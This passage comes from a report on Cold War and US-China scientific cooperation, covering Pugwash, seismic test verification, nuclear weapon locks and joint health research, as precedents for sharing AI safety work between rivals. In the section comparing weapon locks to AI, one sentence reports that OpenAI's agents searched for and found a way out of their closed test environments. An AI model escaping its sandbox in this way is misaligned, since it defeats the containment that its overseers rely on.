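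Soviet leaders may also have signed for reasons that had little to do with the argument. They wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington, and their own missile defence projects had gone badly. If their advisers had already told them that an effective system could not be built, they gave up almost nothing by agreeing not to build one. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the leaders were still hopeful about the technology and needed persuading.

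Even so, Rani calls the case a "big win" for Track 2 diplomacy, which seems too strong if the decisive step is about as likely as not. A reader of the post raised much the same objection. She told another commenter that Pugwash was probably not necessary for the treaty but contributed very significantly to it.

The treaty may not have had one decisive cause. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the treaty's supporters served three aims at once: disarmament, stability, and advantage over the other side. Governments and factions could then support the same text without agreeing on a theory of nuclear war.

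Even if Pugwash deserves a large share of the credit, the treaty probably did little to reduce the danger directly. Rani notes that the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972 and that neither country had near-term plans for a shield against a full-scale attack. The treaty did more for relations between the two governments. Together with an agreement on offensive weapons, it was their first bilateral arms control deal, and it made later talks easier.

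The meetings cost very little money, and no one has shown that they gave away military secrets. Rani found no sign that either government used Pugwash to pass on information about its missile defence plans. The scientists shared an argument rather than devices such as permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Estimating the size of a distant explosion

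Scientists could contribute more tangibly to limits on nuclear testing, because those limits raised a measurement problem. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate didn't approve it until 1990. Both countries said they were observing the limit in the meantime, but from 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

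Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how the United States estimated the size, or yield, of a Soviet test. The explosion sends waves through the earth. Seismic stations abroad measure the height of the fastest ones, called P waves, and convert it into a magnitude. Analysts average the results and work back to the yield with a formula based on earlier explosions of known size:

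*M = A + B* log *q* + bias correction

Here *M* is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants. The bias correction is needed because some rock carries seismic waves better than others. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens the waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test held in Alaska in 1965, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

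In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that Soviet tests needed such a correction. To avoid underestimating their yields, it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, so legal tests near the limit could look like violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine report that all of them fell within the scatter expected from legal tests.

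Officials also exaggerated what the remaining uncertainty meant. They said the method was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test registering as 150 or less was under 1 in 40. Errors were also as likely to make an illegal test look larger as smaller, so nobody could rely on them to hide a violation.

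Better data could reduce the uncertainty. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power of *1/√Z*. Two methods each accurate to a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. But the additional methods relied on waves that were often too weak to detect from far away. Stations inside the Soviet Union would help detect them, and explosions of known size near the test site would help establish the right correction.

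In 1979, the United States had proposed one such station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet government agreed. After the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, the US government decided that its technology export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment.

Van der Vink and Paine are not neutral. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, and in the article he and van der Vink accuse the Reagan administration of using technical doubts to delay one. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had reached a similar conclusion on the central technical question in 1988.

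### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him, soon proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Thomas Cochran, who co-wrote the article, had been developing a similar plan at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

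Cochran presented his plan at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to run seismic stations together near the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Cochran (1987) said in a talk, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an American export licence for the instruments in just over a week. Seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and their Soviet colleagues set up the first station on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

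The stations recorded earthquakes, industrial explosions, background noise and American nuclear tests in Nevada. The Nevada tests were especially useful for the disputed bias correction. Seismic waves weaken by the same amount between Nevada and Kazakhstan in either direction. Because the American government knew the size of its own tests, it could calculate this weakening and apply the result to Soviet tests. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

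But the stations couldn't record the explosions in dispute. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the government insisted on switching off the instruments around each test. A military official flew in to seal them, and they couldn't restart until another visit, so they were off about half the time. Cochran replied that the stations were mainly meant to show how to detect secret tests, not to measure announced ones. The shutdowns also gave the NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which the government had not previously announced.

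The American government was obstructive too. It gave the visiting Soviet seismologists visas for only seven days, and it would not let them see the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. The Soviet government refused, so the two teams chose the Nevada sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples. Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until 1988.

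Von Hippel and two colleagues, who all took part in the events they describe, believe that the display of Soviet openness had a dramatic effect in the US House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House voted to stop tests above 1 kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not support a moratorium until six years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so it is hard to give the stations much credit for the eventual law.

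The Natural Resources Defense Council's work had a clearer effect on monitoring. It showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its territory, and government scientists could build on that. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal to let the US Geological Survey place 12 stations in the Soviet Union. Yet by April 1988 the Survey, a consortium of American universities and the Soviet Academy had begun a joint programme, and by 1993 they planned a network of about 20 stations across the former Soviet states.

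### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. American officials claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30%. But the result depends heavily on knowing the exact layout underground. According to van der Vink and Paine, a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb can change the estimate by some 50 kilotons.

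CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, since someone has to install the cable beforehand. Some officials apparently saw this as an advantage. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete test ban welcomed the method's limitations because discussing it took time away from work on a ban.

In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories joined diplomats in Geneva to resolve the dispute. They agreed that each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, and that both sides would measure the yield there. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first opportunity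 for scientists from the rival laboratories to work together.

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because CORRTEX reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. American officials insisted the true yield was below the limit. TASS, the Soviet state news agency, agreed, reporting that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. Nobody outside the two governments could fully check these figures, and the United States refused to release the data from the Soviet test. But the CORRTEX reading was well within the method's stated error, so it was not evidence of cheating. Seismologists had for years made the same point about Soviet tests that appeared to exceed the limit.

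The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, with new verification rules. The James Martin Center credits the experiment with making this possible. Van der Vink and Paine think the long delay had more to do with a dispute in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. They also note a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits. It seems most likely that the experiment removed a real obstacle, but only after both governments wanted it removed.

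Ratification changed little about the tests. The two countries had carried out about 500 underground explosions since the limit took effect in 1976, and both claimed to have respected it. The more lasting gains were a precedent for inspections at sensitive sites and some trust between the people who would carry them out. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered personal contact with American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result.

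Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for cooperation on AI safety, and it fits their definition of collaboration better than anything Pugwash did. It is a good example of rivals testing a measuring tool together. But the scientists had a signed treaty to work from and a single number to check.

### State control and the secret biological weapons programme

Critics of these exchanges point out that the Soviet participants weren't really private individuals. Their government decided who could attend Pugwash, watched them there and, especially in the early years, hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. Evangelista identified one participant as a KGB agent. Despite Velikhov's remark about permission, the Kazakh stations needed approval from the top of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU). The party's Central Committee gave it in *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated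 the day the first station was set up. In the same document, the committee told the party's propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report.

One of the American seismologists recruited for the project told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets of having motives other than science, but he still thought the experiments were worth doing.

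One reply is that the participants' closeness to the state also gave them influence. A Soviet scientist with no ties to the leadership would have spoken more freely, but those in power would have had little reason to listen. A second reply applies only to measurements. A conference delegate's sincerity is hard to judge, but a seismometer in Kazakhstan records an explosion in Nevada the same way whatever its hosts' motives are. The state could still decide when the instruments ran, as the shutdowns during Soviet tests showed.

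The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more serious problem for supporters of cooperation. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Pugwash had held workshops on chemical and biological weapons since 1959 and, according to the history on the Nobel Prize website, helped to prepare the convention. These contacts did not expose the programme. Western governments learned its scale largely from defectors, beginning with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

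Pugwash contacts may even have made a false Soviet story more believable. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Pugwash contacts helped the biologist Matthew Meselson become the first US expert to see medical records from the outbreak, and in the 1980s he considered the official explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson and his colleagues then traced the outbreak to the facility through fieldwork.

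Supporters of scientific exchange can fairly answer that conversation was never a substitute for inspection. Seismic stations around the world can detect a large nuclear explosion, but a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Soviet aims also differed between the two cases. Gorbachev wanted a test ban and gained from showing that outsiders could verify one, while the Soviet leadership wanted to keep its biological weapons. AI development looks more like the laboratory because it is hard to check from outside, which is why verifying AI claims has become a research field.

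Sverdlovsk also weakens the argument that a government would have little to gain from hiding an accident on its own soil. The Soviet authorities concealed the accident there for 13 years because admitting it would have revealed a weapons programme they had promised not to have. A government that lost control of an AI system during secret military work might keep quiet for the same reason.

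## Nuclear safety devices and know-how shared between rivals

The United States has several times had to decide whether to help a nuclear rival make its weapons or bomb materials safer. In 1962 it publicly described a lock for nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviets would learn of it. Twenty years later it refused China's request for such locks. In the 1990s it worked with both Russian and Chinese laboratories on guarding nuclear material. These decisions are the closest historical precedents for giving a rival a technique that makes its AI systems safer.

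### The permissive action link

A permissive action link, or PAL, prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first ones were fairly simple combination locks. Engineers later built the lock into the weapon's electronics, and newer versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A PAL protects against unauthorized use by people such as thieves or officers acting without orders. Designers use other methods to guard against fires, crashes and other accidents.

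The United States developed the locks for weapons it had stationed in Europe, some of them with allied forces. Officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until his officials had plans to install locks. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), he decided to buy them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops. Parts of the military had resisted because they feared losing their independence and thought the locks might fail in a crisis.

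The United States had similar reasons to want locks on Soviet weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have destroyed an American city, and the United States might have mistaken the launch for a deliberate attack. Kennedy's memorandum was secret, but that December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, explained the purpose of the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, without revealing their design. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would copy the idea.

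The United States lost very little by giving the speech, but the speech's effect is hard to establish. Soviet engineers later fitted coded locks to their weapons, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control over the officers who held the weapons, and they might have added the locks without American encouragement.

The locks are also a historical example of something like risk compensation. Once Kennedy had a plan for locks, he was willing to send more weapons to Europe, which offset part of the added safety. The total risk did not necessarily rise, since many locked weapons may well be safer than fewer unlocked ones.

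### Complexity and sensitive knowledge

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why governments share some nuclear safety technologies with rivals and not others. A government may benefit if a rival's weapons are safer, but sharing the technology may reveal secrets about its own weapons. That risk depends on the technology's complexity and how much sensitive knowledge goes with it.

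Competent engineers can build a simple lock from a general description. Building a complex one takes practical know-how, which specialists pass on by working together, answering questions and correcting mistakes. Their answers may reveal how the donor's weapons work, so governments are unlikely to share complex technologies unless specialists on the two sides already trust each other.

Ding compares American decisions about four countries. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union a description of a fairly simple lock for nuclear weapons. By the 1990s the technology was much more complex, and the United States helped Russia extensively, with scientists from both countries working closely together. China and Pakistan did not get the locks.

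The state of political relations can't easily explain this pattern on its own. McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis, while China made its request in 1982, when Washington and Beijing were cooperating against the Soviet Union. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of other differences between them. Russia in the 1990s was a collapsing superpower whose unguarded nuclear material caused wide alarm, and Pakistan had only just tested its first weapons.

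### China's interest in weapon locks

Most of what outsiders know about China's interest in the locks comes from Americans who dealt with Chinese weapons scientists. The most detailed account is in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997 and strongly favoured cooperation.

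His predecessor but one, Harold Agnew, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and Agnew took the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibited this. Agnew thought this response was very short-sighted.

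The legal objection looks weak. The treaty forbids countries from handing over nuclear weapons or control of them, and from helping countries without such weapons to make them. A lock is not a weapon, and China had possessed nuclear weapons since 1964. The officials may have had other reasons they did not give Agnew.

Chinese scientists raised weapons safety again in 1994. By then Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China mostly relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a warhead's conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off accidentally. Hecker proposed weapons safety as one of four subjects for cooperation, but the State Department restricted the initial work to nonproliferation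 and safeguarding nuclear material.

China may have obtained locks elsewhere. Hecker's team suspected in 1994 that Russia had helped. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together around 1992, and a Chinese letter from 2020 refers to their continuing cooperation. As far as Hecker can tell, they concentrated more on the science behind nuclear weapons than on safety.

### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

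The formal exchange began in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts with Chinese scientists, as Prindle (1998) recounts in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Hecker objects that "it wasn't quite that simple". The request followed a proposal from the American laboratories and more than a decade of visits.

The American partners were the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Other laboratories with experience of safeguards joined later. The Chinese partners were the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy. American scientists had to coordinate everything with a group of officials from six government bodies. They could not follow up the research ideas they had discussed with Chinese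 weapons scientists during a visit in October 1994.

Much of the work concerned the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material. Protection and control mean keeping unauthorised people away from the material and limiting who can move it. Accounting means knowing how much there is and where, so that staff notice if some goes missing. Instruments can measure plutonium or uranium without altering it. None of this requires explaining how a warhead works, so by Ding's reasoning it should have been fairly easy to share.

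A Chinese steering group began meeting the Americans in 1995. Workshops followed in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, where the two sides showed Chinese officials and nuclear industry managers how separate devices and procedures could work as one system for guarding nuclear material.

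The exchange involved only a small part of the Chinese weapons programme. In 2004 a former head of the weapons academy, Hu Side, told Hecker that about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding material and related subjects. The academy mainly wanted cooperation in basic science, partly because that would be a cheaper way to strengthen its own research.

### The Cox Report and the end of the programme

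In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, an American warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

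The committee finished a classified version of its report in January 1999, concluding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short.

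The allegations ended the exchange. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) describes the programme as "canceled" after the committee's claims. According to Hecker, American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories for the next few years.

China spied on the American nuclear weapons program, but nobody has shown that it used the laboratory exchange to do so. In April 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the head of American intelligence that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and had probably used it to speed up later weapons work. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads. It also thought contacts between the laboratories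 could help safety and nonproliferation, and urged a separate assessment of them.

The dates also count against blaming the formal programme. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop, so the documents he brought can't have come from the workshops or joint projects. They could in principle have drawn on earlier visits, because Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since the 1970s. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* maintains that, contrary to the committee's suggestion, contacts were subject to elaborate controls from the beginning.

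Critics make a stronger case when they argue that such exchanges teach rivals how to run a laboratory, and Hecker partly supports them. He believes Chinese scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets. The Chinese weapons academy later adopted much of the American approach, including the close connection between computer models and experiments. A visitor who spends a year at a good laboratory can learn how it operates even if warhead designs stay classified. But much of this learning seems to have come through universities and scientists returning from abroad, so cancelling the workshops would have done little to prevent it.

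The United States gained information too. Los Alamos wanted rock samples from Lop Nur to understand how explosions at the site sent waves through the ground, and Agnew brought some back. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 were associated with intelligence analysis, and Hecker says their hosts knew it. It is hard to say which country gained more from the cooperation, because China had more to learn about science and the United States had more to learn about a secretive weapons programme.

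### Two words that prevented a restart

Both governments showed interest in resuming the exchange a few years later. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to the Chinese general responsible for weapons research to propose it. The general wanted another letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Officials in Washington agreed to the first statement but not the second, because they still believed that the United States had gained nothing.

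This was partly a matter of personal honour. Hu told Hecker that the Cox Report had also done great damage in China, where the public largely accepted that the country's weapons pioneers had relied on stolen designs. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration put the two conditions in writing, so the exchange with the weapons academy never resumed.

Civilian cooperation recovered more easily. Pacific Forum, an American research institute, reports that the two countries held a second demonstration of safeguards technology in 2005 and agreed in January 2011 to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security. The centre opened outside Beijing in 2016. American and Chinese specialists had also improved security before the 2008 Olympics at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues.

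It is uncertain how much this improved the security of China's weapons material. Hecker writes that he doesn't know how far the military sites adopted the new practices, because direct contact had ended, but elsewhere he credits the cooperation with greatly improving security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is safer to rely on. He saw lax or missing precautions at the civilian institute in 1994 and dramatic improvement on later visits, but he had no comparable view of the military sites after the 1990s.

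Even the civilian contacts have since shrunk. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI held an unofficial (Track 2) meeting with two Chinese organisations at the centre the governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### The longer programme with Russia

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia had an enormous stock of weapons and nuclear material, and its laboratories could barely pay their staff. The American government feared that weapons or material would be stolen and that weapons scientists would leave for other countries. It paid for better security through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, while the American laboratories worked directly with their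 Russian counterparts.

This cooperation also covered more sensitive matters. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. By 2004 the laboratories had worked together for more than ten years. Most of this cooperation ended in 2014, when relations broke down over Russia's annexation of Crimea.

Hecker took part in both programmes and describes the Russians as peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45 or 46. American scientists probably revealed less that was new when they explained a safety measure to Russian colleagues than to Chinese ones, and could expect to learn more in return. They also had more freedom to choose subjects with Russia than with China, which helped them build the personal trust that Ding considers important.

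Trust between scientists was only part of why the Russian programme succeeded. Russia also needed money, and its weakness made the danger obvious to both governments. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China but did not, and without it officials in Washington had less reason to overlook their fear of espionage.

### How well the comparison fits AI

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case to argue that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own sake. The comparison works well in one respect, because the United States did not have to trust the Soviet Union or verify anything before describing the lock. If the Soviet Union ignored the idea, the United States was no worse off, and if it used it, both were safer. A developer is in much the same position when it publishes a safety technique that is cheap,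 effective and of no other use to a rival.

A lock, at least in its early form, can be separated from the nuclear weapon it protects. It makes the weapon harder to misuse but no more powerful, and an engineer can describe it without describing the bomb. Some AI safety measures are similar. A developer can explain how it isolates test agents from the internet, or who must approve access to a model's weights, without revealing how it trained the model.

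Many other AI safety methods are part of the training itself, so an engineer can't remove the safety from the model and hand it over separately, like a padlock. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, can make a model both better behaved and more useful, so sharing the method may also help the recipient build more capable AI.

A more important difference for misaligned systems is that a PAL guards against people, so its closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard against theft or misuse. A warhead doesn't search for a way around its lock, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their closed test environments and found one. The PAL is therefore a rather weak precedent for sharing methods that stop a system from pursuing the wrong goals.

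One-point safety is a closer match because designers have to build it into the warhead. Such built-in measures can also be hard to separate from capability. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that their remaining nuclear tests were for safety improvements. He later learned from the work of Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, that a test during his visit had demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate insensitive explosives. But the same series helped make Chinese warheads safer, smaller and lighter, so an outsider who helped with one aim could easily have helped with the others.

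China's position in AI today looks more like Russia's in nuclear weapons than like China's own in the 1990s. If its models trail American ones by only about half a year, discussing safety may reveal little that Chinese developers won't soon discover anyway. But AI companies, unlike nuclear laboratories, compete for customers, and even a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money.

RAND suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, and that the two countries could concentrate on procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents. This would probably reduce the chance of passing on capabilities, but it would not necessarily protect the cooperation from politics. Guarding and counting nuclear material was about as far from warhead design as the weapons laboratories could get, yet the programme still collapsed over suspicions about leaked secrets, although nobody has shown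 that it leaked them.

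## American and Chinese public-health and civil science since 1979

American and Chinese civil scientists have worked together for longer than the two countries' weapons laboratories did, and through more disputes. The formal basis for their cooperation is an agreement that President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The US government then saw China as a partner against the Soviet Union. The two governments have since become rivals but have kept the agreement, in a reduced form and with one short lapse.

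### An umbrella agreement

The agreement sets general terms for cooperation but does not commit either country to any particular project. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as an umbrella under which individual agencies make their own arrangements, which number about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements in fields from agriculture to nuclear fusion. The general terms allow the two sides to exchange scientists, students and information and to run joint projects. Both sides publish the results unless they agree otherwise, and each country's own laws still apply.

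These rules cover work between government agencies. Universities and companies can cooperate without them, although supporters of the agreement believe it encourages them to do so. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the official approval that the agreement gives with helping joint science to flourish, from growing numbers of graduate students to partnerships between established laboratories.

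China has probably gained more than the United States. Critics say that it used joint work to fill gaps in its own research. In 2017, American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and brought the United States no commercial benefit. Officials on both sides praised a clean energy research centre that the two governments set up in 2009, but some American companies objected that it gave away basic intellectual property and helped Chinese makers of electric cars.

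Richard Suttmeier, who wrote a report on the subject for a congressional commission in 2014, agrees that China benefited most, largely because it started far behind. But he told the South China Morning Post, in *Clock ticks down for China-US science deal amid tech theft fears*, that cooperation would be harder without a US-China science agreement. His report also found that American university places and technology transfers, which did much for China's rise, were largely outside the agreement's terms. If so, ending it would have done little to slow China. The balance may also be changing. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) argues that the United States can now learn from China in the fields where China leads.

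### Folic acid and neural tube defects

One joint medical project of the 1990s clearly helped both countries. It tested how well a daily dose of 400 micrograms of folic acid, a B vitamin, prevented neural tube defects when taken on its own. These defects occur when the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord fails to close in the first four weeks of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. The most common in the United States are spina bifida, which can cause paralysis, and anencephaly, which is fatal. In 1992 the American government recommended that all women who could become pregnant take this dose of folic acid every day.

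From 1993 to 1995 the Chinese health ministry ran a folic acid campaign in one northern province, where neural tube defects were very common, and two southern ones, where rates were closer to American levels. At their compulsory premarital examinations, women were told to buy folic acid pills and take one a day until the end of the third month of pregnancy. Health workers counted the remaining pills each month. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University evaluated the results, according to the CDC's *Folic acid use in China reduces neural tube birth defects* (1999). The areas suited the study because few women outside the campaign would have been taking folic acid, which local shops did not sell and manufacturers did not add to food.

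Berry, Li and colleagues (1999), in *Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China*, compared 130,142 women who took folic acid at any time before or during pregnancy with 117,689 who did not. They found 102 affected pregnancies in the first group and 173 in the second. The more informative comparison is between women who took the pills around the time of conception and women who registered before pregnancy and took none:

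| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, no folic acid | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Defects per 1,000 pregnancies, folic acid around conception | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reduction that Berry and colleagues report | 85%, among women who took more than 80% of their pills | 41%, among all who took it around conception |

Women chose whether to take the pills, so the campaign was not a randomised trial, and those who took them may have differed in other ways, such as diet. The northern result is strong enough that this probably doesn't matter much. The southern result is less secure, since its margin of error runs from a 3% reduction to a 64% one. Zhou, Crider and colleagues analysed 626,042 pregnancies from the same monitoring system, including many outside the campaign, in *Periconceptional folic acid use prevents both rare and common neural tube defects* (2022). They found a reduction of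 81% in the north and 26% in the south, but the southern figure was not statistically significant.

Both countries used what they had learned. China made folic acid a target of its national plan on birth defects for 2002–2010 and, after a health reform in 2009, included the pills in a package of public services for rural women, according to *Socioeconomic inequality in periconceptional folic acid supplementation in China*. In *Population red blood cell folate concentrations for prevention of neural tube defects* (2014), the American researchers Crider, Devine and colleagues combined the earlier data with data from a later Chinese trial to estimate how much folate women need in their blood to prevent neural tube defects. Their estimates agreed with the rates of these defects in the United States before and after manufacturers began adding folic acid to food.

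Neither country had to reveal anything sensitive. The pill was simple, its purpose was public, and it gave neither country an advantage over the other. Most AI safety techniques, by contrast, also make AI systems at least somewhat more capable.

### Disease surveillance before COVID-19

The two countries also cooperated on detecting new diseases, which depends more on personal contact. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China* (2009) lists a Chinese disease-control official's work at CDC headquarters in Atlanta among the agreement's achievements. The CDC also had an office in Beijing with American and Chinese staff.

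That office shrank from 44 people in March 2017 to 14 in March 2020, according to CDC figures in *Biden Exaggerates CDC Cuts in China*. Most of those who left were Chinese nationals. The division responsible for stopping new outbreaks shrank from 14 people to 5 and lost all four of its American posts. Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist, had been advising a training programme for field epidemiologists inside China's disease-control agency. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to Reuters reports in KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020) and Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*.

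Joe Biden, then running for president, blamed Donald Trump in May 2020 for the cuts to CDC staff in China. Greenberg (2020) rated his claim half true in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*. Biden had muddled the numbers, and rivalry with China was not the only reason for the cuts. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, Congress had given the CDC about $600 million for disease detection around the world. That money ran out in 2019, and the CDC had already decided to concentrate on ten countries, not including China.

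No one can know whether the missing staff would have given an earlier warning of COVID-19. There was little time to gain, since a doctor in Wuhan raised the alarm on 30 December 2019 and the Chinese government declared an emergency on 20 January. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, thought that more Americans in the office might have helped. Quick might have heard about the new illness from people she had trained, but they might have kept quiet for fear that local officials would accuse them of spreading rumours, as happened to the Wuhan doctor.

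According to the Congressional Research Service, China had also reportedly withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. The cuts removed one possible source of warning, but the evidence doesn't support blaming them for the pandemic's spread.

### The Wolf Amendment

As these ties weakened, the American government also tightened research security, the rules meant to stop foreign states from gaining sensitive knowledge through academic and industrial collaboration. An early example is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who introduced it. Congress has attached this clause to NASA's annual budget since 2011, and it bars the space agency from spending money on bilateral work with China. The clause also covers the White House science office, which oversees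 the 1979 agreement on the American side.

Congress can authorise exceptions. NASA can also proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of transferring technology or data important to national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity won't involve Chinese officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. In 2023 NASA used this route so that scientists it funds could apply to study Moon samples from a Chinese mission.

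The security argument is fairly strong here, because rockets and satellites have obvious military uses and China's space programme has close links to its armed forces. But officials can apply such a rule more widely than intended. In 2013 the organisers of an astronomy conference at a NASA centre turned away Chinese scientists. Wolf objected that his clause covered only bilateral activities, and NASA reversed the decision.

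### The China Initiative and the case for research security

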